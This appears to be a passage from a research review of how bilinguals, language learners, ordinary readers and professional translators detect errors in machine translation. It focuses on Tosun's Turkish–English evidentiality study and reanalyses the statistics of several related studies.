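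**Dominance in Turkish.** In Tosun's sample, all the early bilinguals said that their English was better than their Turkish. None of the late bilinguals did. About a third of them considered their English weaker, and the rest considered the two languages equal. No statistical adjustment can separate two factors that coincide this completely. Suppose that each one adds to or subtracts from a person's firsthand score:

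score = 0.75 + b × (started English early) + c × (stronger in English)

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if false. Both are 1 for every early bilingual and 0 for every late bilingual. The early bilinguals' average of 0.32 therefore shows only that b + c = −0.43, so the age of starting English could account for all of the gap or none of it.

Tosun acknowledges that age of acquisition, chronological age and proficiency overlap too much in her sample to isolate the effect of any one. She also describes the late bilinguals as more proficient overall. Their ratings across the two languages average 6.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for the early bilinguals, but they are two points higher in Turkish and one point lower in English. The difficult part of the task was in Turkish, and the late bilinguals also used Turkish much more in daily life than the early bilinguals did.

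**Schooling and literacy.** The Sydney heritage speakers had all their education in English, and most learned to read Turkish only after they could read English. They spent about 0.9 seconds on each step of the sentence, compared with 0.7 for the emigrants. Slow reading should have mattered less in Tosun's experiment, which had no time limit. The listening results also make it unlikely that reading difficulties are the main problem.

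School could still matter in other ways, since a child who spends ten years in Turkish classrooms reads novels and writes essays as well as learning the alphabet. According to Karayayla and Schmid, some heritage speakers end up with nativelike command of the family language and others with rudimentary skills. They give instruction in that language as one possible reason, along with the amount and quality of what the person hears.

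Schools in Turkey teach the two endings as the "seen past" (*görülen geçmiş zaman*) and the "heard past" (*duyulan geçmiş zaman*). This is very close to the rule Tosun used to score the answers. Someone who remembers this explicit rule from school can use it to reject a translation, while a heritage speaker may only feel that something is wrong.

Reading times from Sydney fit this account. Both groups read the later words of a sentence faster after a mismatched ending than after a matching one, although with -miş the difference appeared sooner among emigrants. It is unclear why mismatches would make people read faster. But the heritage speakers had clearly registered a difference, even though they went on to accept about half of these mismatched sentences.

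Spanish provides a similar case. It requires the word *a* before some direct objects, mainly people. The Sydney researchers review work by Jegerski in which heritage speakers, like late bilinguals, slowed down when *a* wrongly appeared before an inanimate object. However, the heritage speakers' judgments at the end of the sentence did not distinguish correct sentences from incorrect ones.

Instruction alone does not seem to be enough. In *Better late than early*, Tosun and Filipović tested 58 people, including some who had learned Turkish late as a second language. Participants translated firsthand information more accurately than non-firsthand information in all conditions. Tosun also cites research in which second-language learners of Turkish struggled with the uses of -miş. A classroom rule may help someone judge a short written sentence with an obvious clue, but it probably helps less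 when they have to work out from context whether a speaker saw something.

**Chronological age.** The early bilinguals in Tosun's experiment were on average about 15 years younger than the late ones, and many were still teenagers. Teenagers may have less patience for judging 80 sentence pairs, and less experience of situations in which it matters who saw what. But youth cannot explain the Sydney results, because the heritage speakers there were all between 20 and 45. The researchers also adjusted their analysis for age and verbal working memory, the ability to hold words in mind for a short time.

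**Experience with MT** is the least convincing of the six explanations. Late bilinguals reported using MT more often than early ones (about 27 compared with 16 on a scale from 0 to 100), and frequent users might learn where the software tends to go wrong. But Tosun planted the errors herself, so familiarity with real MT would have been of limited help. Experienced users should also have done better on non-firsthand sentences.

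How well people know Turkish, including how much they use it now, probably explains most of the gap. The same weakness appears in tests that use no English and among heritage speakers well past their teens. The evidence is much less clear on whether dominance, schooling or explicit knowledge contributes most, because people who grow up in Turkey generally have more of all three.

### When early bilinguals might do better

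Research on second languages usually finds an advantage for people who start early. Much of it uses grammaticality judgment, in which participants decide whether a sentence is acceptable in the language. Abashidze and colleagues describe a study by Weber-Fox and Neville of Chinese speakers who had started English at ages ranging from infancy to over 16. Only those who started after 11 were slower to process English sentences, but even a delay of one to three years reduced accuracy in judging grammar. Another study in their review, by Hartshorne and colleagues, found strong statistical evidence that people can reach nativelike command if they start before the age of 10 to 12.

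Judging grammaticality is similar to finding fluency errors, since both require noticing that a sentence is wrong in one language. Early bilinguals should therefore be at least as good as late bilinguals at finding clumsy English in a translation from Turkish.

Heritage speakers could also do better on adequacy errors that depend on a fine distinction in English. *Doktora gitmeliydi* means "She should have gone to the doctor", which implies that she did not go. If the software translates it as "She must have gone to the doctor", the English implies that she did. A late bilingual could understand the Turkish perfectly but miss the error by confusing "should have" with "must have". A heritage speaker who knows the Turkish construction would have a good chance of noticing it.

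Tosun's experiment tested the opposite combination, difficult Turkish and easy English. The Turkish ending was difficult for many heritage speakers, while "apparently" and "it seemed" are common English expressions that people who rate their English at 6 out of 7 would normally know. This favours people with stronger Turkish. Experiments with difficult English and easy Turkish might well produce the reverse result, but none of the studies of evidentiality tests this.

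Starting early does not guarantee an advantage either. Some of the research that Abashidze and colleagues review suggests that proficiency affects how the brain processes a second language more than starting age does, and in some studies late bilinguals processed sentences much as monolinguals did. Other researchers emphasise education and length of exposure. An emigrant who has worked in English for twenty years might catch the mistranslated doctor's visit as reliably as her daughter.

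### A design that would separate the explanations

Recruiting more heritage speakers and emigrants would make the comparison more precise but would not show which difference between the groups matters. A better experiment would include people whose language histories don't follow the usual pattern. Participants could all be between 25 and 45 and use MT about equally often, to control for chronological age and experience with MT.

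| Group | Started English | Stronger language | Education in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in Turkey, bilingual nursery or primary school | Before 7 | Turkish | Full |
| Raised in Turkey, English from secondary school | After 12 | Turkish | Full |
| Heritage speakers with several years of Turkish school | Before 7 | English | Partial |
| Heritage speakers without Turkish school | Before 7 | English | None |
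| Native English speakers who learned Turkish as adults | Birth | English | Language classes |

The two groups raised in Turkey differ mainly in when they started English. If they detect Turkish evidentiality errors equally well, starting age has little effect of its own. Comparing the two heritage groups would show whether schooling helps. Testing the adult learners would show how well someone can detect these errors with explicit rules and little childhood exposure. To test the effect of language dominance, the researchers could add emigrants who started English late but now live almost entirely in English, and see whether they have lost the advantage in detecting these errors.

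All participants would take separate vocabulary and grammar tests in Turkish and English, since self-ratings are a weak substitute. They would then check translations containing planted errors in evidentiality, errors in fine English distinctions such as "should have" versus "must have", and plain mistakes such as a wrong date. Presenting half of the sentences as recordings would reduce the effect of literacy. The researchers would report catch rates and false rejection rates separately.

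The sample would have to be much larger than Tosun's. With groups as small as hers, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is large, nearly a full standard deviation. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability takes about 64 people per group, or 320 for the five groups in the table. Researchers would also need to measure family background, because recruitment could introduce differences between the groups. Turkish children who attend bilingual nurseries often have wealthier and better-educated parents.

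Another option is to treat starting age as a scale instead of dividing participants into groups. Schmid and Karayayla (2020), in *The Roles of Age, Attitude, and Use in First Language Development*, did this with 92 Turkish–English adults who became bilingual at ages from 0 to 42. They tested how well participants produced Turkish words, word forms and sentence structures, and compared the results with starting age, experience and attitudes. A similar study with a translation-checking task could estimate the effect of each factor without an arbitrary cut-off at 12, but only if it included enough people who started English young and still have strong Turkish.

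## How well learners, ordinary readers and professional translators find errors

Tosun's participants checked single sentences for one kind of planted error. Other researchers have studied errors that translation software made on its own, and people who use machine translation for everyday reasons, such as teenagers doing English homework or adults reading a recipe. These errors are more realistic, but the researchers often measured something other than detection. Some recorded how long readers looked at an error, and others asked people to correct errors the researchers had already pointed out.

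### Language learners

Chung used a task similar to Tosun's. Forty-seven Korean learners of English read a Korean sentence and then its English translation, and rated the translation's accuracy on a four-point scale. Some translations contained errors that arose from differences between the two languages in sentence structure, word forms and meaning. The learners generally found it harder to reject mistranslations than to accept correct translations.

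Chung also found that keeping the Korean sentence in view did not help the learners and even interfered with how they processed the errors. The learners had always read the Korean first, so the experiment compared a source they could still see with one they remembered. A single sentence is easy to remember, and looking back at it may have interrupted their reading of the English. Looking back may also have led some learners to read the Korean meaning into English that did not express it. A four-page lease is too long to remember in the same way, so people who check long documents probably still need the source in front of them to compare with the translation, as is usually advised.

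*Processing of Machine Translation Errors by Korean Learners of English* (2024) reports a follow-up in which 25 learners did the same task while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Learners with better English distinguished more clearly between accurate and inaccurate translations, and were particularly good at recognising errors involving English proverbs or the subject of a sentence. Learners with weaker English looked at subject errors more often and returned to them more, but still had difficulty telling accurate translations from inaccurate ones.

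Subject errors are common in translations from Korean because Korean speakers can leave the subject out, so software has to supply one in English and sometimes supplies the wrong one. Yoon and Chon (2022), in *Machine Translation Errors and L2 Learners' Correction Strategies by Error Type*, give an example from a school textbook, which Google Translate rendered as "Look at this man. Don't you think you need help?" The Korean meant that the man needed help. Both English sentences are grammatical, and the second would be normal in another conversation. Only 19 of the 97 pupils in the study corrected it properly, even though Yoon and Chon had underlined the mistake.

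The pupils were 15 or 16 years old and had studied English since they were 10. To find realistic errors for them, Yoon and Chon took the official Korean translations of passages in English textbooks from 13 publishers and put them through Google Translate. They tabulated 540 errors, a little over one per 100 words. About three quarters were mistranslations of a word, phrase or sentence, and most of the others were grammatical.

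After a 40-minute training session, the pupils took a test with ten of these errors, two of each of five types. They compared the underlined English with the Korean and wrote corrections without a dictionary. The table shows the average share of available marks they received, by level of English.

| Type of error | Low | Middle | High | All pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated word | 54% | 64% | 75% | 63% |
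| Mistranslated phrase | 62% | 76% | 79% | 71% |
| Mistranslated sentence | 35% | 56% | 75% | 53% |
| Word order | 57% | 76% | 90% | 72% |
| Verb tense | 41% | 38% | 55% | 44% |
| All errors | 49% | 62% | 75% | 60% |

Better English helped most with mistranslated sentences, where the high group scored 40 percentage points more than the low group. It made no significant difference to scores on verb tenses. In one tense item, Google Translate wrote that Leonardo da Vinci "has been assigned many roles" in the 1480s, and only 20 pupils changed this to "was assigned". The error does not change the meaning, so comparing the sentence with the Korean would not have helped much. Pupils needed to know which tense English uses for a finished period.

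The three groups also differed less in English proficiency than their names imply. On a test scored out of 30, the high group averaged 28.3, the middle group 26.2 and the low group 19.7. The test was evidently too easy to separate the better pupils well, and a harder one might have revealed larger effects of proficiency.

Yoon and Chon say that pupils corrected about 60% of errors overall, but this figure seems to include credit for imperfect answers. In one item, Google Translate had confused two meanings of the Korean word *mal*, "horse" and "words", and produced "A soft horse is stronger than a sharp sword". Only 12 pupils replaced "horse" with "word". If only they had scored on this item, the average for mistranslated words would have been at most 56%, even if every pupil had answered the other item of that type perfectly. The actual average was 63%, so some pupils must have received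 credit for other answers, which included "speech", "language" and "tongue".

The pupils' scores also do not show how many errors they would have found by themselves. Most people would notice that something is wrong with "a soft horse", including pupils who could not think of the right word. But a pupil who can easily change "you need" to "he needs" when it is underlined might miss the error at home. The share of errors they would have found could therefore be higher or lower than 60%. The test does give a rough upper limit on how many of these errors the pupils could have corrected unaided, since the underlining can only have helped.

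For many users, noticing errors is more important than being able to fix them. Users who can't fix an error can still ask a friend or rephrase the original if they notice it, but they will probably send the message if they don't.

Yoon and Chon also asked the pupils how they had arrived at each correction. Out of ten items, the pupils said they had on average guessed from context in 3.4, translated literally from the Korean in 3.1, and used something they had learned or heard before in 2.1. They chose these answers from a short list, and the answers may not be very accurate. Still, the pupils reported guessing from context at least as often as translating from the Korean, even though they had the Korean text beside the English and had just practised comparing the two.

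Other studies that Yoon and Chon review also found that stronger learners did better. In Kliffer's experiment, university students edited machine translations from French into English. The weak students left 118 errors, the average students 53 and the strong students 12. These totals depend partly on how many students were in each group, but the differences are large. In an earlier study by Chung, learners with better English made more corrections, especially to units longer than one word.

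The type of error that gives learners the most trouble may depend on the language they are translating into. When English-speaking trainee translators learning Chinese edited machine-translated Chinese, they were best at finding and correcting accuracy errors, less successful with vocabulary and least successful with fluency. The advanced learners did better than the intermediate ones, mainly on vocabulary.

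This matters for bilinguals who use MT to write in their weaker language. They know what they meant to say, which helps them catch changes of meaning if they can read the output well enough. But they may be unable to tell whether it sounds rude, childish or odd. Greater proficiency should help with both, although the results for verb tense suggest that even fairly good learners find some errors hard to spot.

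### Ordinary readers and eye-tracking

Many people read translations without looking at the source. Kasperė, Motiejūnienė and colleagues (2023), in *Is machine translation a dim technology for its users?*, studied this kind of reading with 30 native Lithuanian speakers. Eleven were professional translators, editors or revisers, and 19 were ordinary MT users. They all read a 371-word recipe that Google Translate had translated from English, and they knew it was a machine translation.

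The researchers chose 12 stretches of text that contained errors and 12 that did not, each 18 to 20 characters long. The software itself made the errors. Some changed, added or omitted meaning or left words untranslated, while others were wrong word endings. An eye-tracker recorded how long each reader looked at each stretch. Readers then answered questions about the recipe and rated its quality, its usability and their satisfaction with it.

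| | Professionals | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time spent on the errors | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Share of reading time spent on the correct stretches | 11.8% | 10.4% |
| Average quality rating (3 to 15) | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Average usability rating (3 to 15) | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Average satisfaction rating (3 to 15) | 3.5 | 5.8 |

Professional translators and ordinary readers both looked slightly longer at the errors than at the correct stretches. Kasperė and colleagues conclude that professionals spend more time on machine-translated text, possibly because they read it more critically, but the evidence for this is weak. Professionals looked longer than ordinary readers at both the errors and the correct stretches, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.79 for errors and p = 0.67 for correct stretches). The extra time professionals gave to errors was 0.8 percentage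 points, compared with 1.3 for ordinary readers. On a related measure, which also includes the time when the eyes are moving within a stretch, ordinary readers spent slightly longer on the errors (a median of 18.7 seconds, compared with 17.9 for professionals).

A longer gaze does not show that a reader judged something to be wrong. The stretches with errors contained different words from the correct stretches, and people read rare or complicated words more slowly even when those words are correct. A wrong ending can also slow a reader briefly without her consciously noticing it. She may stop at a strange phrase, work out what it probably means and carry on, thinking she has understood it. If she guessed wrong, the eye-tracker will still record a long gaze at the error that misled her.

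A short gaze is equally ambiguous. Kasperė and colleagues suggest that professionals may see mistakes almost instantly. If so, a professional might recognise an error and move on faster than someone still puzzling over it. Conversely, the Korean learners with weak English looked repeatedly at subject errors but were still poor at judging the translations. The Sydney heritage speakers also read sentences with mismatched endings at a different speed from correct ones, but accepted about half of the mismatches.

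Researchers also cannot tell from readers' ratings what their gaze means. In an earlier experiment by Kasperavičienė and colleagues, ordinary readers of a machine translation into Lithuanian looked longer and more often at errors than at correct text. But the time they spent on errors did not correlate with how acceptable they found the translation as a whole. A reader could study every error and still consider the text good enough for her purpose.

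In the later experiment, ordinary readers who gave the recipe a low quality rating spent 12.2% of their time on the errors, compared with 10.4% for those who rated it higher. They also spent more time on the correct stretches (10.7% compared with 9.4%), so they may simply have read both more carefully. Professionals who rated the text more usable, by contrast, spent more of their time on the errors (14.3%) than those who rated it less usable (12.4%).

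These subgroups are very small, and their sizes are uncertain. Kasperė and colleagues count 19 ordinary readers when describing their method but 21 when dividing them by rating. The average ratings fit a group of 19. The difference between ordinary readers and professionals could easily be due to chance, and it gives no reason to treat a long gaze as a sign of disapproval.

The ordinary readers were less negative about the translation than the professionals, though Kasperė and colleagues describe them as more positive. Each rating combined three statements scored from 1 to 5, so a neutral total would be 9. The ordinary readers' satisfaction score was 5.8, roughly "somewhat disagree" on each statement, and the professionals' was 3.5, close to the minimum of 3. Satisfaction was the only one of the three ratings on which the groups differed significantly.

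The ordinary readers therefore seem to have known that the recipe was poorly translated, but they may not have known which parts to distrust. For example, a reader could dislike the clumsy grammar and still believe a wrong oven temperature.

The four comprehension questions better indicate whether the errors misled anyone, because they all concerned passages that contained errors. Kasperė and colleagues write that the professionals did better, but they report medians of 2 correct answers for professionals and 3 for ordinary readers. Either the statement or the medians must be wrong, so the results cannot show which group understood more. In both groups, at least half of the readers answered one or more questions wrongly. Two professionals and two ordinary readers answered none correctly, although two of the questions were true-or-false and they could have guessed at them.

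Wrong answers could reflect inattention as well as mistranslation. Readers with no correct answers had spent little time on the errors, and Kasperė and colleagues suspect that these readers were not concentrating. A comparison group that read a corrected version of the recipe would have helped show how many wrong answers the errors caused.

Kasperė and colleagues review several studies that compare raw machine translation with a corrected version. Rossetti and colleagues asked 61 people to read and evaluate crisis messages, some of them raw machine translations and some edited by a person. Editing made no significant difference to how well readers thought they understood the messages or how much they trusted them. People with weaker English were more positive about the unedited versions. Hu and colleagues found that 66 Chinese participants with limited English rated unedited output only slightly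 lower than edited output.

Similar ratings could mean that readers overlooked the errors or that the errors were too minor to affect them. Guerberof Arenas and colleagues observed 79 people completing tasks with machine-translated, human-translated and original English text. The number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between versions, although efficiency and satisfaction did. In this situation a reader could miss quite a few errors without practical harm, but might be just as inattentive to a translation in which an error mattered.

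### Students and professionals who edit translations

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation until it is fit for use. It is a stricter test than reading because the editor has to repair errors as well as find them.

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, compared how well college students corrected machine translations from two generations of Google's software. In a 2014 experiment, students had edited output from Google's statistical system, which assembled translations largely from words and phrases in existing ones and often produced awkward sentences. Yamada repeated the experiment with the same source text and output from Google's newer neural system, which is much more fluent.

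The students' final translations contained fewer errors with the neural system, but the students corrected a smaller share of the errors that were there. The two results are compatible because the number of errors left depends on how many the software makes as well as on the editor:

errors left = errors in the output × (1 − share corrected)

A final translation can improve even when students correct a smaller share of the errors. Suppose an older system makes 20 errors and students correct 70% of them, leaving 6, while a newer system makes 10 and students correct 50%, leaving 5. Editing removed 14 errors in the first case and only 5 in the second, but someone who compared only the finished translations might not notice that the students had contributed less.

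Yamada found no significant difference in mental effort between the two experiments, so the lower correction rate does not seem to result from students becoming lazy. Errors in fluent text are probably harder to find. It is also possible that the neural system removed the easy errors and left the difficult ones, in which case the students' ability might not have changed. Under either explanation, someone who depends on the editor receives a text in which a smaller share of the machine's errors has been corrected.

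The comparison also suggests that good software does not replace training. Even with neural output, the students' edited translations did not meet professional standards.

Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019), in *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, measured the eye movements of professionals at the European Commission's translation department as they post-edited. They modelled which reading behaviours were associated with correcting three types of error. Some measures covered the first moments after the eyes landed on a word, while others included time spent rereading earlier text.

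This design avoids one weakness of the Lithuanian experiments because it links what people look at to what they do next. A correction is good evidence that the editor judged something to be wrong, but an uncorrected error is harder to interpret, because she may have missed it or noticed it and decided that the sentence was adequate.

It is unclear how much professional training improves error detection. The Lithuanian professionals were much less satisfied with the recipe than ordinary readers, but their eye movements and comprehension scores do not show that they found more of its errors. They also had no source text to compare it with, which gave them little chance to use their skills. Better evidence comes from a study of language students, in which Zhang and Torres-Hostench found that those trained in post-editing identified and corrected more errors than an untrained group, and did so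 faster.

Kasperė and colleagues, Yoon and Chon, and Yamada all used versions of Google Translate that are now several years old. Current language models make fewer errors between widely used languages, and their output is at least as fluent. If the pattern in Yamada's comparison continues, people who check this output will find a smaller share of the errors that remain. Obvious errors like the soft horses have presumably become rarer, but a wrong "you" in an otherwise natural conversation could still occur.

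### Disagreement among experts

Researchers must decide where the errors are before they can count how many were missed. In Yoon and Chon's study, one researcher and an experienced English teacher reviewed the translations together until they agreed completely, which does not show how often they would have disagreed if they had worked separately. Kasperė and colleagues used a standard classification of more than 100 error types to select 12 distinct errors from their recipe. Errors selected this way may be clearer than the average error and therefore easier to find.

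When annotators work separately, they disagree a good deal. As described earlier, Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between rounds of human annotation with an F1 score, which was 0.51 for the location of errors. The score for two annotators is

F1 = 2 × errors both marked ÷ (errors marked by the first + errors marked by the second)

If two annotators each mark 20 errors and 10 of them coincide, F1 is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. If a researcher scored the second annotator's marks using the first's as the answer key, the second annotator would catch 10 of the 20 errors and miss the other 10. Her remaining 10 marks would count as false rejections because they are not in the key.

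A bilingual user's catch rate should be compared with that of experts who take the same test without seeing the answer key, rather than with 100%. Experts disagree with one another, most of all in long passages, where they might not score much more than 50% themselves. A user who finds half of the errors on an expert's list may therefore have done about as well as another expert would.

Counts of false rejections are affected too, because annotators rarely agree on which passages contain no errors. A participant may reject a passage for a legitimate reason, such as a poorly chosen preposition, but the researcher will record a false rejection if the passage is marked as error-free in the answer key.

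In experiments with single sentences, a simple calculation shows how much a faulty answer key could matter. Suppose that the key labels half of the translations as right and half as wrong, and that a share *e* of the labels in each half is mistaken. If participants judge the mislabelled sentences as they would any others, then

measured detection score = (1 − 2*e*) × true detection score

If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect checker would score 0.8 instead of 1, and someone with a true score of 0.5 would score 0.4. If the labels were random (*e* = 0.5), everyone would score 0. Label errors therefore make people look worse at checking than they are and make differences between groups look smaller.

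This correction would not suit Tosun's experiment, because the doubtful labels there are concentrated in particular types of sentence instead of being spread evenly.

Disagreement about what to correct may also help explain why people seem to become worse at checking as software improves. Professional translators have agreed less about what to correct in neural output than in statistical output. Other competent translators might also have left alone some of the errors that Yamada's students did not correct. If so, the correction rate fell partly because the errors in the output changed, and a similar effect is likely with the best language models.

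Experts may disagree about whether a sentence is too formal, but they would hardly disagree about a dose that is a thousand times too high, so detecting errors is not just a matter of taste. Researchers could separate clear errors from debatable ones by asking five experts to mark the same translations independently, then reporting participants' catch rates by how many experts marked each error. A participant who accepts a sentence that only two experts marked may agree with the other three, whereas accepting one that all five marked is clearly a miss.

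## What questionnaires say about preference for machine translation

Tosun's late bilinguals were better than her early bilinguals at detecting errors in firsthand sentences, yet they reported a stronger preference for machine translation (MT) in three of the four settings she asked about. She concluded from regressions that age of acquisition and some of the detection scores predicted preference, but those regressions have serious problems. Larger surveys suggest that people often choose MT for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

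### Preference, use and trust among Turkish–English bilinguals

Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to report how often they used MT tools, how much they trusted the accuracy of the output, and how much they would "prefer to be translated by MT in need of a translator" in medical, legal, academic and daily settings. The standard errors in the last column of the table are calculated from the published statistics.

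| | Late bilinguals | Early bilinguals | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, medical | 52.1 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Preference, legal | 60.3 | 41.8 | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| Preference, academic | 49.0 | 64.3 | −15.3 | 6.6 |
| Preference, daily | 51.5 | 27.4 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Frequency of use | 26.8 | 16.4 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Trust | 66.3 | 63.2 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

These scores are average slider positions, so a score of 52.1 does not mean that 52% of the group preferred MT. But Tosun writes the overall averages as percentages in her discussion.

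The difference in preference for medical settings is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The other three differences are between two and three times their standard errors, and only the one for daily settings would still be significant after correcting for four comparisons. Tosun does not report these comparisons, but she tested whether the effect of setting differed between the groups, and it did (p < 0.001). Late bilinguals gave roughly the same ratings in all four settings. Early bilinguals preferred MT more in academic settings than in legal ones (p = 0.03) or daily ones (p < 0.001).

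Early bilinguals gave daily settings their lowest rating for MT preference, and late bilinguals gave legal settings their highest. Neither group matched its preference to the stakes, which would presumably mean wanting MT most in daily life and least in hospitals and courts.

Preference may partly reflect need. Many of the early bilinguals were teenagers, so "academic" probably made them think of homework. Someone who speaks Turkish at home and English everywhere else has little use for a translator in daily life. The question also doesn't specify an alternative to MT, so participants might have compared it with a professional interpreter, a bilingual relative or no help at all. A participant who speaks both languages well rarely needs translation between them, so she may have been imagining a situation involving a third language, such as a hospital visit in Spain.

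When asked an open-ended question about their preference, participants commonly mentioned easy access, low cost and convenience. Tosun does not count the answers or compare the groups, but these reasons help explain how someone could notice errors and still want the software. A person who can correct its mistakes may even risk less by using it.

The average trust rating was about 65 out of 100, so it is strange that Tosun concludes the bilinguals preferred MT despite lacking trust in it. The two groups' ratings were close, but with a standard error of 7, the true difference could be more than 10 points in either direction.

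Participants answered these questions before judging any translations, which makes sense because seeing so many wrong translations could have lowered their trust. The ratings therefore reflect their existing opinions of MT and may not show what they would prefer just after seeing it fail. The researchers did not observe participants relying on MT, so a high preference score reflects only what participants said about an imagined situation.

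### Four regressions on preference

Multiple regression estimates how much an outcome changes with one predictor when the other predictors stay the same. Tosun ran one regression for each setting, with the preference rating as the outcome. The five predictors were age of acquisition, trust, frequency of use, and two detection scores for non-firsthand sentences, one for each direction. Asterisks in the table mark coefficients with a published p-value of 0.05 or less.

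| Predictor | Medical | Legal | Academic | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Turkish to English | 1.62* | 1.53* | 0.59* | −0.35 |
| Detection, English to Turkish | −1.05* | −1.07* | −1.07* | 0.16 |
| Age of acquisition | −1.39* | −1.80* | −0.45 | −0.99* |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.29* | −0.37* | −0.71* |
| Frequency of use | −0.19 | −0.23* | 0.19 | 0.30* |
| Variation explained (R²) | 65% | 68% | 50% | 75% |

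Age of acquisition significantly predicted preference for MT in every setting except academic ones. Tosun interprets the negative coefficients to mean that late bilinguals preferred MT more, but she does not state how she coded this variable.

In medical, legal and academic settings, people who were better at judging Turkish-to-English translations preferred MT more, while those better at judging English-to-Turkish translations preferred it less. Tosun calls this contrast intriguing but does not explain it. In daily settings, neither detection score was significantly related to preference.

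People who trusted MT more preferred it more in legal settings but less in academic and daily ones. The coefficients for trust in legal and medical settings are almost identical (0.29 and 0.26), with p-values of 0.05 and 0.09, so there may be no real difference between the two settings. Tosun treats trust as mattering in legal settings but not in medical ones, and suggests that people choose more cautiously in law because clear communication is so important there.

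### Problems with the regressions

Tosun labels the coefficients *B* in the text, which usually means raw units, and *β* in a table, which usually means standardised units (standard deviations). Only standardised units are plausible. Detection scores run from −1 to 1, so with a raw coefficient of 1.62, the worst and best possible checkers would differ in preference by about 3 points on a 100-point slider, far too little to account for much of the variation.

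Standardised coefficients usually lie between −1 and 1, and can only fall outside this range when the predictors are correlated with one another. Seven of the 20 coefficients do. The results can then be very odd. Suppose that Tosun entered age of acquisition as two groups, as in her other analyses. Her standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 28.8 points for legal preference, and a variable that divides 36 people into 15 and 21 has a standard deviation of 0.493. The legal coefficient then corresponds to a gap of

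1.80 × 28.8 ÷ 0.493 ≈ 105 points

between a late and an early bilingual with the same trust, frequency of use and detection scores. The slider is only 100 points long, and the groups' averages actually differed by 18.5 points. In medical settings the same calculation gives a gap of about 91 points, compared with an actual difference of 9.3.

The amount of overlap between predictors can be worked out from the published figures. Statisticians measure it with a variance inflation factor, which is 1 for a predictor that is unrelated to the others. With 30 residual degrees of freedom,

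variance inflation factor = (coefficient ÷ t)² × 30 ÷ (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor for age of acquisition is between 6.2 and 6.3 in the medical, legal and daily regressions. It should be the same in all three because they use the same predictors, so the agreement is further evidence that the coefficients are standardised. A value of 6.2 means that the other four predictors account for about 84% of the variation in age of acquisition. The data include very few early and late bilinguals who are alike on those four predictors, so the regression's estimate of how such bilinguals would differ is largely extrapolation.

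The same problem affects the detection scores, with factors of about 4.5 for Turkish to English and 3.3 for English to Turkish. When two overlapping predictors have large coefficients with opposite signs, the predicted preference depends mostly on the difference between the two scores. For someone who scores one standard deviation above average in both directions, the effects partly cancel, so her predicted medical preference is 1.62 − 1.05 = 0.57 standard deviations above average and her predicted academic preference is 0.48 below. The regressions therefore do not show whether better checkers generally want MT more or less.

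The Turkish-to-English score is also a doubtful measure of detection, because participants lost points for accepting plain English translations that a professional might well write. This condition has the most debatable answer key, and it produced the strongest detection predictor in medical and legal settings.

Tosun reasonably left out the firsthand scores because they overlapped too much with other predictors, but those were the sentences on which late bilinguals did better. Her observation that late bilinguals preferred MT despite detecting more errors therefore compares group averages. It doesn't show that the individuals who caught more errors in those sentences were the ones who preferred MT.

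The regressions also don't control for chronological age or proficiency, so the coefficient for age of acquisition may include the effects of both. Adding them would hardly help, because 36 people and five predictors already leave only about seven people per predictor, and common rules of thumb recommend at least 10 or 15.

Of the 20 coefficients tested, 14 were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with about one expected by chance if nothing predicted preference. A strict correction for 20 tests would leave nine significant, of which only one involves trust and none involves frequency of use.

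### Three different sample sizes

More people seem to have answered the questions on use and trust than took the detection task. The degrees of freedom in the comparison of preferences imply yet another number of participants (N in the table).

| Analysis | Degrees of freedom | Calculation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and trust, compared between groups | 45 | N − 2 = 45 | 47 |
| Preference, compared across four settings | 126 | (4 − 1) × (N − 2) = 126 | 44 |
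| Regressions on preference | 30 | N − 5 − 1 = 30 | 36 |

The standard errors of the preference ratings fit a sample of 44. If both groups had the same spread of answers, the squared ratio of their standard errors gives the ratio of their sizes. For medical settings this is (7.21 ÷ 6.58)² = 1.20, and the other settings give the same result. A sample of 24 early and 20 late bilinguals would give this ratio, while the 21 and 15 in the detection task would give 1.40.

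About eight people, five of them late bilinguals, may therefore have rated their preferences without contributing detection scores. If so, a quarter of the late bilinguals whose preference ratings were averaged are missing from the detection results. The claim that late bilinguals detected more errors and also preferred MT more would then be based on two partly different groups of people.

Tosun's overall averages, 46 for medical settings and 53 for legal ones, are also inconsistent with each other. Late bilinguals would have to make up about a third of the sample to produce the first and about 60% to produce the second. Missing answers might explain some of the discrepancy, but the paper does not mention any.

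Still, something in the questionnaire or the detection scores seems to be related to preference. Five meaningless predictors would explain about 14% of the variation among 36 people on average, and these explain between 50% and 75%. A table of simple correlations, which Tosun could produce from the existing data, would make it much easier to identify what is related to preference.

### Satisfaction in larger surveys

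Larger surveys usually cover satisfaction or accuracy instead of preference, and they don't test whether respondents can find errors. Nunes Vieira, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Machine translation in society*, surveyed 1,200 UK residents in July 2019. The sample matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, and 911 respondents had used MT. Kasperė, Horbačauskienė and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Sustainable Use of Machine Translation*, analysed 347 of the 402 responses to an online survey in Lithuania. They recruited through social media; 81% of respondents were women, and 70% had a higher education.

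About 93% of the UK users were satisfied or very satisfied with MT, and 80% described it as accurate or very accurate. In Lithuania only 44% were satisfied or very satisfied, while 47% were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Kasperė and colleagues point out that software companies have invested less in Lithuanian than in larger languages, so the output is worse. Four fifths of the UK users had used MT for leisure and 41% for play or out of curiosity, whereas the most common purpose in Lithuania was work.

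Both surveys probably overstate how satisfied people in general are with MT, because people who dislike it tend to stop using it. The Lithuanian satisfaction figures leave out 46 respondents who did not use MT, a fifth of whom said that this was because of its quality.

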